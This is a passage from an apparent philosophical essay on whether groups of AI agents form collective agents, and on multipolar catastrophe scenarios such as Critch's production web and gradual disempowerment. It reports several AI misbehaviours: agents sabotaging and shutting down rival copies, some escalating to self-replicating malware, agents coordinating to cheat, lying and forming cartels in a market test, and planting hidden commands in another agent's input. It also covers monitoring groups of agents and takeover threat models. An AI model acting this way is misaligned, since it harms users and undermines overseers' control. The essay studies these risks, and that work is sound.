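Simple algebra explains the result under VCG. The sum of many functions of the form *aq − bq² − dQ²* has the same form, and its coefficients are the sums of the citizens' coefficients. The country therefore maximises a utility function of its own, and the small remaining error comes from estimating that function. Median voting doesn't guarantee this, so its result is better evidence that the method can find collective agency that nobody built in.

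The failure under random dictator probably occurs because the network learns how each citizen's preferences have changed, but not who will be drawn to decide. Once we know the five dictators, the five-agent model fits perfectly, because each country has its dictator's preferences. But then the agents are the dictators, and each country is only a front for one of its citizens, a case that Pettit's tests would exclude.

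These results also bear on *Redundant Group Agency*, where Moen doubts that treating groups as agents helps predict their behaviour, because members may vote strategically. VCG removes the motive to lie, but so does random dictator, since a vote counts only if the voter is chosen to decide. Honest voting is therefore not enough to make a group predictable as an agent.

The baseline is weak, however, because it ignores the interventions. Almost any sensible model should beat it under VCG and median voting. A better comparison would be a second neural network that predicted pollution directly from the interventions, without assuming that countries have goals. If that network did just as well, the agent model might still be easier to understand, but we couldn't attribute its good predictions to agency. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity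 ahead of realism.

### Does everything become an agent?

An obvious objection to this approach is that it makes everything an agent. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. He answers that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up beliefs and desires to fit.

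The mathematical version of the lectern is a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value. Every action is then a best response, so anything counts as an agent that maximises this function. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this and point out that such a model is never wrong only because it doesn't really predict anything. They therefore define a non-trivial agent in a way that excludes anything whose policy never changes, including the lectern.

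Taken literally, the definition is too broad. A system that changed its policy haphazardly whenever something changed elsewhere would still meet it, because the system would be maximising a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, and its changing policy would make it non-trivial. The definition therefore also needs to require that the goal rule out some of the things the system could have done. Jørgensen and colleagues' remark about empty predictions suggests that they would agree. Their simulation meets this stricter standard, since a country's utility function implies a specific level of pollution, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

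*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* defends the intentional stance where a mechanical explanation would miss what different pieces of behaviour have in common. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and no single chemical process covers all of them. Similarly, one clever manoeuvre by a population of AI agents is weak evidence of a collective goal, because a single mechanism might be enough to explain it. The evidence would be much better if the agents reached the same result by several unrelated routes.

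Predictive success comes in degrees, so if agency is a matter of predictive success, it does too. Jørgensen and colleagues describe their simulation as measuring the degree of collective agency under different voting mechanisms. The percentages they report depend on the baseline, the neural network and the kinds of intervention, so nobody could use them as a general scale to show, for example, that a country under median voting is more of an agent than a team of coding agents.

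It is less clear whether agency also depends on the observer. A review of Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* notes that we want the answer to "Does Ford believe it should lower prices?" to be the same whoever interprets Ford, and suggests that her view may need an idealised interpreter. Dennett thinks that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Two rival interpretations may do equally well, which would also be an objective fact.

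Jørgensen and colleagues' test works in much the same way. The modeller chooses the variables, the translations and how much error to tolerate, and the team thinks these choices should depend on the context. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a population is an agent, but once they agree on the choices, they can calculate the answer. Safety researchers should probably choose the interventions they might need, such as shutting down some members or cutting a communication channel.

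### Agents made of agents

In the voting simulation, both citizens and countries are agents. Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. He uses Dennett's stances to decide when a collective is an agent, and is interested in systems where it is useful to treat both the collective and its members as agents.

Kulveit has three requirements for the theory. The objects at every level must be of the same type, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the larger agent gains agency in a way that harms its parts. It must also represent goals and beliefs, including goals that one level has about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more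 loyal. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew something about conflict but had no common mathematics for it.

The voting model meets the first requirement, since its citizens and countries have utility functions of the same form, but it does little to meet the others. Its countries have no goals about their own citizens, and it doesn't describe countries that gradually make their citizens less able to act for themselves. This could be a serious gap for AI populations, because a collective that made its members easier to control would be especially worrying.

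A reviewer of Kulveit's post proposed a toy model of "collective intent", in which a decision shows intent if it is the only best choice for some beliefs and some utility function. For example, two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each player's decision can show intent, because flipping is the best choice for a player who expects the other to counter whatever they pick. The pair's joint decision can't show intent, because two coin flips give the average utility of four outcomes, and choosing the best of those outcomes directly would be at least as good. The definition also excludes constant utility functions, under which no choice is ever the only best one.

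### What the view implies for a team, a swarm and a market

Many teams are agents on this view, including some that List and Pettit would not count as agents. We can predict what the three reviewers will do under the premise-based procedure by treating them as one agent that wants to release safe and authorised changes and believes what the majority believes. They don't need to be able to keep promises to count as an agent. If one system plans and the rest follow, a single-agent model will also predict the team well, so the operator should intervene to find out whether the agent is the team or the planner. If only replacing the planner changes what the team pursues, the planner is the agent. A shared task is not enough to make a group an agent, as the example of the two agents stuck with the old file format shows.

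At the start, the swarm of fifty coding agents is not an agent. Treating it as one agent that wants bug-free software would predict that others take over the work if one crashes, and at this stage none would. Once the agents have begun to share notes and check each other's edits, the operator can repeat the test by removing the agents that do the checking or deleting the shared file. If others take over the checking and rebuild the file elsewhere, treating the swarm as one agent predicts behaviour that fifty separate models of bug-fixers would miss. But Jørgensen and colleagues' models describe systems that have settled down. They don't capture the period when agents are still changing their strategies in response to one another, which may be the most important period for a swarm.

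On the predictive view, a market is usually not an agent, but this answer is less firm than List and Pettit's. Unlike the lectern, a market reacts to taxes and shortages in regular ways, but it is hard to find a goal that predicts those reactions. In the pollution model, five identical countries with *a*/*b* = 2 and *d*/*b* = 0.04 produce a total pollution of about 4.2 when they act separately. A single agent that controlled all five and cared about the harm to each would stop at 2.5. Predicting the group's behaviour from its members' common good would therefore give a badly wrong answer, and the same holds for AI traders that use up a shared resource. Some other goal might still fit, since in what game theorists call potential games, self-interested players behave as if they were jointly maximising a single function. Such a market would count as an agent on the predictive view, even if none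 of the traders had ever thought of its goal.

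## Goals and abilities as properties of individual systems only

Individualists hold that a group does something only in the sense that its members do it together, so they will question the claim that a market can have a goal none of its traders has ever thought of. Stoutland (2008), who thinks groups really do act, distinguishes two ways of denying this. Eliminativists say there are no social agents, so talk of a group's intentions is really about individuals. Reductionists accept that groups have intentions, but define them in terms of what the members intend, believe and do.

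### Acting together without a further agent

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of the ordinary plans of individuals. His example is two people who travel to Boston together. They share an intention to do so if they meet five conditions:

- Joint aim: each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
- Interlocking: each intends that this happen partly because the other intends it too, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
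- Meshing: each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that each responds to what the other does.
- Interdependence: each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
- Openness: each is able to know all this about the other.

If each of us intends that we travel together, the normal demands of planning lead us to coordinate, so no third mind is needed. Anyone who intends an end has to find means to it and avoid plans that conflict with it. If my end includes your getting to Boston, I have a reason to help with your luggage, just as I have a reason to buy my own ticket. Interdependence also answers the objection that I can't intend what you will do. If I can trust you to carry on as long as I do, whether we travel is largely up to me.

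Two coding agents that have to move a program to a new database might meet these conditions. Their instructions can give them the joint aim. Bratman allows the more complicated intentions to remain implicit in how someone is disposed to act, so the operator can look for them by breaking one agent's half of the work and checking whether the other helps. Meshing also looks achievable, because the agents can read each other's edits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* also point out that Bratman doesn't explicitly require the plans to mesh, only that each agent intends them to. A common log provides openness, unless the agents also have private instructions. Interlocking fails if one agent gets the other's help by slipping hidden commands into its input, as it does in the car boot example.

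Interdependence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Many agents would finish their half of the job even if the other agent had stopped, because they are instructed to. An operator could change this by splitting the permissions so that neither agent can succeed alone.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and only for small groups. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), he also leaves out groups in which some members have authority over others. His account covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, so it doesn't cover an AI team with a planner. An individualist could turn to a simpler account by Seumas Miller, which Shussett summarises. For Miller, agents act jointly if each acts intentionally and correctly believes that together they will bring about an end they each have. Subordinates in a team could meet that condition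 if they share the planner's end and are not just following orders.

Grammar is another source of belief in group agents. In "I built a boat", the subject names the agent, so the subject of "We built a boat" may seem to name an agent too, namely the group. Ludwig (2016), in *From Individual to Plural Agency*, argues that such sentences are about several agents of one event. "We built a boat" can mean that each of us built one or that we built one between us. If *x* ranges over us and *e* over events of building a boat, the two readings are roughly:

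- Separately: for every *x* there is an *e* such that *x* is the only agent of *e*.
- Together: there is an *e* such that every *x*, and nobody else, is an agent of *e*.

Neither reading mentions an agent other than the individual builders. Ludwig (2017) denies only that group action involves any agents besides individuals, not that groups exist or that we talk about them. The account also covers things people do together by accident. If fifty AI agents query a server until it crashes, they have crashed it together, even if none of them meant to. Ludwig's account removes one reason for believing in group agents, but the grammar of "we" has little bearing on List's argument, which relies on what social scientists need in order to explain events.

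Margaret Gilbert thinks individual plans are not enough for a shared intention. *Shared intention and personal intentions* argues that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", which makes them a plural subject. One of Gilbert's tests for any account is whether it explains the participants' obligations to each other, such as those between the two friends on a walk. Bratman replies that promises or similar exchanges may create such obligations, but that a shared intention can exist without them. He also doubts that the obligations are always there, for instance if the joint activity is trivial or immoral.

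Gilbert's account is harder for AI agents to satisfy, since it is unclear whether one instance of a model can owe another anything. David Velleman's variant might suit them better. In Shussett's summary, Velleman thinks a commitment need not be a mental state. It can consist of spoken or written words, and people share it by making it public. Agents could easily write such commitments into a common log, though a commitment would have little effect if later instances never read it.

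### The case against group agents

List and Pettit can accept most of this, because they never counted strikers or villagers as group agents. Their argument is about groups with a decision procedure. Moen (2021) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that members who vote strategically control such a group, whatever its procedure.

The three AI reviewers show how. Reviewer A has no objection to the software change, B's only objection is that it isn't authorised, and C's is that it isn't safe. Instead of the premise-based procedure, the operator could use a conclusion-based one, under which they vote directly on deployment and the group adjusts its view of the requirements to fit. If everyone is honest, the choice of procedure determines the outcome. According to Moen, it stops mattering once the reviewers care more about some questions than others:

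| | Reviewers are honest | Reviewers care most about the decision | Reviewers care most about the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | deploy | don't deploy | deploy |
| Conclusion-based | don't deploy | don't deploy | deploy |

If B and C mainly want to stop the change, they vote against both requirements under the premise-based procedure, and they can vote against deployment under the other procedure. If they mainly want the group to share their views on safety and authorisation, Moen expects them to vote honestly under the premise-based procedure and to vote for deployment under the other. He concludes that the members' preferences explain the outcome, so we don't need to mention a group mind.

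His claim about the conclusion-based procedure holds only for some ways of adjusting the group's views. Suppose that after a vote against deployment, the group keeps "safe" and drops "authorised". B agrees with the group on both points and has no reason to lie. C disagrees on both, and can bring the group to its own view on one of them by voting to deploy, which is enough to change the outcome. But if the group drops both requirements, B and C each agree with it on one point whether they lie or not. If both points matter equally to them, neither gains by lying, and the change is not deployed. So the procedure can still affect the outcome when members are strategic.

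Moen also argues that strategic voting can give a group beliefs that make no sense for an agent. In one example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them oppose a policy to cut emissions. To make sure the party rejects it, these two vote against every reason for the policy, including the one about warming. The party now officially denies something all its members believe. Nothing in the party's evidence explains this mistake, so Moen thinks we have to look at the members to explain it. Moen seems right about the explanation, but a realist could reply that people also talk themselves into convenient beliefs against good evidence, and we still treat them as agents.

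Moen concedes that if the members simply preferred to be honest, the procedure would determine the group's attitudes, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. He doubts that anyone can get people to have this preference. List and Pettit suggest a culture in which members approve of honesty, but Moen points out that a majority is unlikely to disapprove of lies that get it the result it wants.

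AI developers can train the members of a group to be honest, which human committees can't do. Hiding the votes wouldn't ensure honesty, because a reviewer who only wants to block a change can vote against every requirement without knowing how the others will vote. But if this training works, Moen's objection no longer applies, and on his own terms a team of honest AI reviewers is a better candidate for group agency than most human committees.

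Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, objects to treating useful ways of talking as evidence that something exists. She takes on three arguments from List and Pettit's *Group Agency*:

- Simplicity: it is often simpler to describe a group as one agent. Spiegel replies that thermodynamics is also simpler than following every particle in a gas, yet we can reduce it entirely to statistical mechanics.
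- Supervenience: the group has a mind of its own, because its attitudes don't follow from its members' attitudes issue by issue. Spiegel replies that if votes don't add up to a consistent view, the members have failed to form a group view or need a better rule.
- Responsibility: sometimes we can only hold the group responsible. Spiegel's example is the fine of about five billion dollars that a US regulator imposed on Facebook. She replies that such penalties always fall on individuals, perhaps on an employee who knew nothing and loses their job.

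The comparison with thermodynamics supports reductionism better than eliminativism. Temperature is real even though we can explain it by the motion of particles, so a group's goal could also be real even if we can explain it by what the members do.

List and Pettit think we are justified in treating a person as an agent because it is hard to predict from their neurons what they will do, and that the same applies to a group and its members. Spiegel answers that we have separate indications that individual minds exist. This answer is much weaker for AI, because the main evidence that a single language-model agent has goals is that those goals help to explain its behaviour. If such evidence isn't good enough for a team, it is hard to see why it should be good enough for the team's members. An individualist about AI therefore needs some other reason to treat only single systems as agents.

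Realists also argue that a group can act the same way after its members are replaced, as Ford would have cut the same prices under different executives. This argument needs more care with AI, because the replacements are often copies of the same model. If the operator replaces all three reviewers with fresh copies and the team's decisions stay the same, this may only show that the copies are alike. Replacing them with different models would better test whether the organisation is responsible for the decisions.

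### One disposition in many copies

Individualists can explain the behaviour of many AI populations in a way they can't explain that of companies. Instances of one model share their weights and training, so what looks like a group's goal may be a single disposition that each instance has. Spiegel, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, gives the example of people who run to the same shelter in a storm. They move together, but each is only trying to stay dry. Fifty copies of a model that all cheat on the same test may likewise be acting individually rather than as a group.

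There is some evidence that copies behave alike. In Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, agents in the same situation generally took the same action, where people would have varied more. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues from the attack on Hugging Face that when one instance becomes misaligned in a particular context, others are likely to become misaligned too. This could happen even with a model that behaves well in almost every context, if it has a misaligned disposition that certain contexts bring out in all its copies.

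Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Many agents may read the same thing, such as a file in a developer's shared code, and something in it may trigger them all. Or bad ideas may spread from agent to agent. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found the risk of such spread easy to mitigate for now, and by Weckbecker and colleagues, who studied a version that works through subliminal associations and would be much harder to filter. The shared file fits the individualist's explanation well, because the agents would react in the same way without interacting. If ideas spread, an explanation also has to include who talked to whom, although how readily each agent is persuaded is still a property of that agent.

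Shared dispositions can make copies of a model misbehave together. Suppose that each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of misbehaving. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one misbehaves, but less than one chance in a million that ten or more do. If they all react to the same trigger, there is a 99% chance that none misbehaves and a 1% chance that all 100 do. A developer who only measures how often a single copy fails would get 1% in both cases. Anderson recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from a different family, because a copy may share the flaw it is supposed to catch.

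To find out whether a shared disposition is enough to explain a group's behaviour, researchers could run the copies separately in identical conditions. If they all still misbehave, they don't need one another to do so. If they behave well alone, the result is harder to interpret, because some individual dispositions show only when other agents are present. Deference to peers is one example. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, a system that directs other agents, played an important role in making them defer to their peers. Testing agents alone may therefore not be enough, so individualists could also put a single agent among simulated peers and see what it goes along with.

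The evidence for correlated misalignment is still weak. Anderson argues mainly from incidents, from which we can't tell how often copies fail together. In the Hugging Face case, an agent was unlikely to find the others' message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on the board were probably not typical. This slightly supports the individualist view, since it suggests that some of the misbehaviour began before the agents formed a group.

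### Is the individual the model or the instance?

Individualists say that only individual systems have goals, but it isn't obvious whether the individual is the model or the instance. If it is the model, hundreds of copies may be one system. Their common goal would then belong to an individual, and the population would fit the classic account of a single capable system with bad goals. If it is the instance, the same copies are hundreds of similar but separate agents.

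The definition of an agent fits a running instance better than it fits the model's weights. A file of weights doesn't represent its current surroundings or act on them, whereas a running copy with a context and a task can do both. Copies can also have opposing goals, as when one wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. Anderson reports an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude agents to convert the same code into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. It would be odd to describe this as one individual attacking itself, or to say that a model sells goods to itself whenever two of its copies trade.

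But the instance is a poor unit for some purposes. If one copy has a dangerous disposition, shutting it down achieves little, because the other copies have it too, so the developer has to change the model. Perhaps the individualist's best reply is that dispositions belong to the model and goals to the instance. This division is sensible, but it means that "the individual system" is sometimes the model and sometimes the instance.

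Rovane (2014) argues in *Group Agency and Individualism* that an agent exists wherever there is rational unity, meaning a single point of view from which someone weighs everything relevant and tries to work out what would be best. Humans are born able to form such points of view, but forming one takes effort, and a body need not contain exactly one. A student who lives in a very traditional home and attends an elite school may reason from a separate point of view in each place, and so be two agents.

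A point of view can also span many people. On the Manhattan Project, General Groves wanted to isolate the teams of scientists for security, but Oppenheimer insisted that they pool their findings and told them not to come to meetings with conclusions to defend. None of the scientists could have done all of this thinking alone, and Rovane thinks that the project as a whole deliberated as one agent. Voting doesn't achieve this, because if the members of a philosophy department vote for the same degree requirements for different reasons, the department has no reason of its own to give its students.

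Rovane writes about humans, but her account also applies to copies of a model. She discusses political theories in which every citizen reasons separately and identically to the same conclusion, and considers this at most a limiting case of group agency, since the group's point of view is no different from each member's. The same is true of a thousand copies that think alike in isolation. But if the copies pooled what they knew, resolved the contradictions and acted on the result, they would be one agent, and so would a group of different models that did the same. An agent could also extend over time, if each instance working on a long job passed its notes and reasons to the next.

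Rovane's view is awkward for the individualist. She agrees that only individuals have goals, but she thinks an individual can be of any size, so the principle no longer rules out group agents. Moen would probably answer that what looks like pooling is often bargaining, because members say whatever helps them get the decision they want. This is a serious problem for a human department, but how serious it is for AI agents again depends on whether training can make them honest.

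### Where this leaves the three test cases

On the individualist view, a team is several agents rather than one. If it has a planner, the planner has a goal and the other agents have the subtasks it assigns them. Without a planner, the members of a small team may share an intention in Bratman's sense. The team of three reviewers consists of three agents and a program that counts their votes, and Rovane would agree as long as the reviewers only vote. If they instead worked out together what all their evidence implied, she would call the team an agent, and the individualist would have to explain why it isn't one.

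The swarm of fifty coding agents starts out as fifty agents, each with its own intention. An agent that edits a module and another that checks the edit may later share an intention, but this doesn't make the swarm an additional agent. If the swarm turns dangerous, the individualist will look for a flaw in the model that all its members share. This explanation is less convincing for a swarm that mixes models from different developers, unless similar training has given them similar dispositions. Such similarity is possible, since the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated across separate test runs.

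Markets are the easiest case for individualists, who see a market as only its traders and a cartel as a few traders with a shared intention. Anderson gives an example in which this way of thinking worked. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to specific parts of the model's training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left them out for Claude Opus 4.8. But some harm in markets doesn't come from a flaw in any trader, so there is no bad disposition for a developer to train away. In the pollution model, for example, the five countries pollute far more than is good for them even though each responds sensibly to the others.

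## Catastrophe without an agent behind it

In the pollution model, the five countries pollute more than anyone wants. People who hold the fourth view think AI could cause a catastrophe in much the same way, without any agent intending it. They can accept that groups can be agents, but they worry that a safety researcher who asks which agent is dangerous may find none and wrongly conclude that there is no danger.

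### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to run their course no matter which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says it applies where roles and market structure, such as monopolies and unions, explain more than facts about particular firms do.

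Critch's main story is about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Competing tech firms sell software that analyses a company's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff for them.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive.
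3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another and with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. Together they no longer need anything from outside the web.
4. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, with generous retirement packages.
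5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, because people need them and the machines don't.

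Critch then changes who does what, but all the versions end the same way. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate quickly enough to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give in. A fast version starts with software that negotiates deals in a new digital currency, and early in the second year self-replicating factories begin to cover the Earth.

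Critch explains this by treating competitive pressure as a control loop. Faster producers grow and slower ones shrink, whichever job companies automate first. We could also say that many agents together destroyed humanity and that none of them was mainly responsible. Critch thinks both descriptions are correct, as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The first suggests reducing competitive pressure, while the second suggests giving every agent a strong preference for human survival.

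### Goals that are easy to measure

The first of two scenarios in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) arises because machine learning is good at pursuing goals when success can be measured quickly. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many strategies and seeing which ones work. It can't use trial and error in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement would show whether it had succeeded. Christiano argues that AI will therefore make people much better at reaching measurable goals than at reaching the goals they care about.

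At first, improving a measure also improves what it is meant to track. A police force that wants fewer complaints may start by preventing crime, but it can eventually do better by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, until their advisers find it easier to convince them they have succeeded than to help them succeed.

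For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system grows more complex, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. This scenario doesn't need any AI system that seeks influence for itself, whereas his second scenario involves systems that do, and that behave well only until they can do better by stopping.

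### When people are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The other reason, which the paper considers easier to overlook, is that these systems have always needed people to function.

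In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful to someone. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who could refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond less to them. Harmful ideologies have also needed human followers, and communities ruined by an ideology often lost out to their rivals.

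If AI does the work, pays the taxes, staffs the police and spreads the ideas, social systems depend less on people in all these ways at once. Using one of these systems to repair another is also hard. For example, a state could tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens, but they would then rely on the state for income when it no longer depended on their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen without a power grab by AI, simply because people and institutions keep following their local incentives.

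These scenarios rest on arguments and stories rather than experimental results, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to give up control of AI would cause human extinction this century. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

### How capable the systems have to be

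| Scenario | Single systems | The whole |
|---|---|---|
| Production web | Can manage and engineer at least as well as human staff | Can supply and defend itself without people |
| Measurable goals | Better than people at hitting a measurable target, including by manipulation | Too complex for people to understand or repair |
| Gradual disempowerment | Cheaper or better than people at almost every job in an economy, state or culture | Can keep running without human work or consent |

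All three scenarios require very capable members but, unlike the classic account, don't require any single system to overpower the rest of the world. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and lists the competence of the AI systems as "variable". That seems too broad for these scenarios, since a company can't dismiss its staff until software can do their work.

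It is less clear that the whole has capabilities in the strict sense, because that requires being able to try. The production web uses up the oxygen, but nothing in the story shows that it was trying to, or that it could have done something else if it had tried.

### Would aligned assistants warn us?

Christiano agreed with some of Critch's main claims, but in an exchange about the production web he doubted that the outcome could be so bad if the AI systems were aligned with their users. He found it strange that shareholders would end up without food or air if every company's AI worked for them. He thought an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading and ask for help to prevent it.

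Christiano also thought that competition would squeeze out human values only very slowly. He estimated that if most investors saved 99% of their income and one saved 95% to spend more on human needs, that investor's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the investor's wealth would grow by a factor of about 6,900 (10,000^(0.95/0.99)), and the share would fall by less than a third.

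Critch replied that the boards themselves would give up control. At first the AI chief executive checks in with the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone. It may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating, but they fail to reach an agreement.

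Christiano counts it as a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its users happy from day to day but drifts away from what they really want. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison holds only if small errors compound before anyone corrects them. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "aligned", but whether good advice would be enough to save the boards is a substantive question.

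The pollution model suggests that advice alone would not be enough, because its countries know exactly what their pollution does and still produce too much of it. They need an agreement they can enforce. Another participant in the exchange thought such an agreement was realistic, because a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and their leaders would also want to survive. Their AI advisers, if honest and competent, would warn them of what was coming.

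This is a good reply to the production web, which ends with everyone dead, including the boards. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, where each step benefits somebody and the advisers may never be able to point to an imminent disaster. A sudden war could also leave no time for advice. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other by promising all-out retaliation, and a faulty detection system sets off a war that kills everyone. People might agree to such a policy because they think it is a sound strategy, although an AI adviser good enough to run a country's defences should be able to see this risk.

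### Misalignment without a goal

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, whether it is a single AI or a whole society. By this definition, an economy can be misaligned even if it has no goals. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, similarly judge effects at the level of the whole system.

We can call an economy misaligned if it consistently rewards behaviour that harms people, without supposing that it wants anything. Defining misalignment by outcomes alone would be too broad, because a hurricane also fails to give people what they want, but it doesn't reward or punish behaviour as an economy does. We might infer that a misaligned agent will deceive its overseers or resist correction, but to infer this about a misaligned economy we would need separate evidence about the companies and AI systems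 in it.

### Will people put up with it?

The scenarios seem to assume that people will not resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the people AI replaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička thinks that without measures such as redistribution, organised conflict could develop between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

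He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, while the Chinese state tightly controls its economy. AI could therefore spread at different speeds and have different effects in each.

*Gradual Disempowerment* responds to both points. It argues that strikes lose their force when employers have an alternative to human workers, that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest, and that countries that hold back may lose power to those that don't. These answers are most convincing late in the process. Early on, when many people would first lose their jobs, companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Jedlička therefore gives a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But the loom-breakers had little lasting effect, and a violent conflict over AI could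 itself be a catastrophe.

### Does an agent come back in?

Critch prefers not to call his processes agents, because he thinks it would be confusing. For readers who want to do so anyway, he suggests an informal definition. Under this definition, a process is an agent if its boundary cuts across those of the agents that carry it out and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them.

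This definition is too broad, because a traffic jam meets it. A jam can last for hours as new cars replace those that leave, and it would survive the removal of any single car. But an agent looks for another way to reach its goal when its usual one is blocked, whereas a jam dissolves when the police open another lane and does not re-form elsewhere.

We can apply this test to the production web. Suppose governments ban direct trade between fully automated companies. One company hires a person to sign its contracts and makes a profit, and the rest soon copy it. Trade across the web then continues despite the ban. This doesn't require the web to have a goal, because each company is seeking its own profit.

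A better test is an obstacle that hurts every company but that no company would gain from removing on its own. For example, a court case might overturn a tax on robots but cost more than any one company would save. An agent that wanted the web to produce as much as possible would pay for the case. Competing companies would probably each wait for someone else to pay. They could form an association to share the cost, and the association might well be a group agent, but the production web doesn't depend on one.

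In Christiano's scenario, large attempts at repair meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers". This can look like one agent defending itself, but it doesn't require a common plan. If a reform threatens thousands of police forces and companies, their AI systems can each protect their own measured results. The population only has to be robust, and it can be if the individual systems find new means when someone blocks the old ones.

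The same is true of most of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but its most extreme scenario includes states that seek their own survival and power with no regard for people. Such a state would be an agent on List and Pettit's account, and probably on the predictive view too. A process that starts with no agent behind it could therefore produce one.

The distinction matters to regulators because an agent could coordinate its opposition to a rule. If the web is only a robust process, regulators can expect many separate attempts to evade the rule, which they may be able to stop by making evasion unprofitable. An agent may also sacrifice some of its members' profits to defeat the rule, or act before the rule takes effect.

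### What to regulate

Critch wants researchers to work on ways for AI companies and countries to bargain and cooperate, as well as on aligning single systems. He adds that some robust processes are useful. He endorses a proposal to have private regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI, so that the rules could keep up with the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring how much influence people are losing. Economists could track AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the profit it costs. It also proposes AI delegates that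 would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for people to follow.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes a more technical proposal, the "governance graph". It is partly a response to markets in which AI agents divide up the business without being told to, while each pursues only its assigned goal. The graph formally describes who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitoring, rewards and sanctions should then make obeying the rules each agent's best choice.

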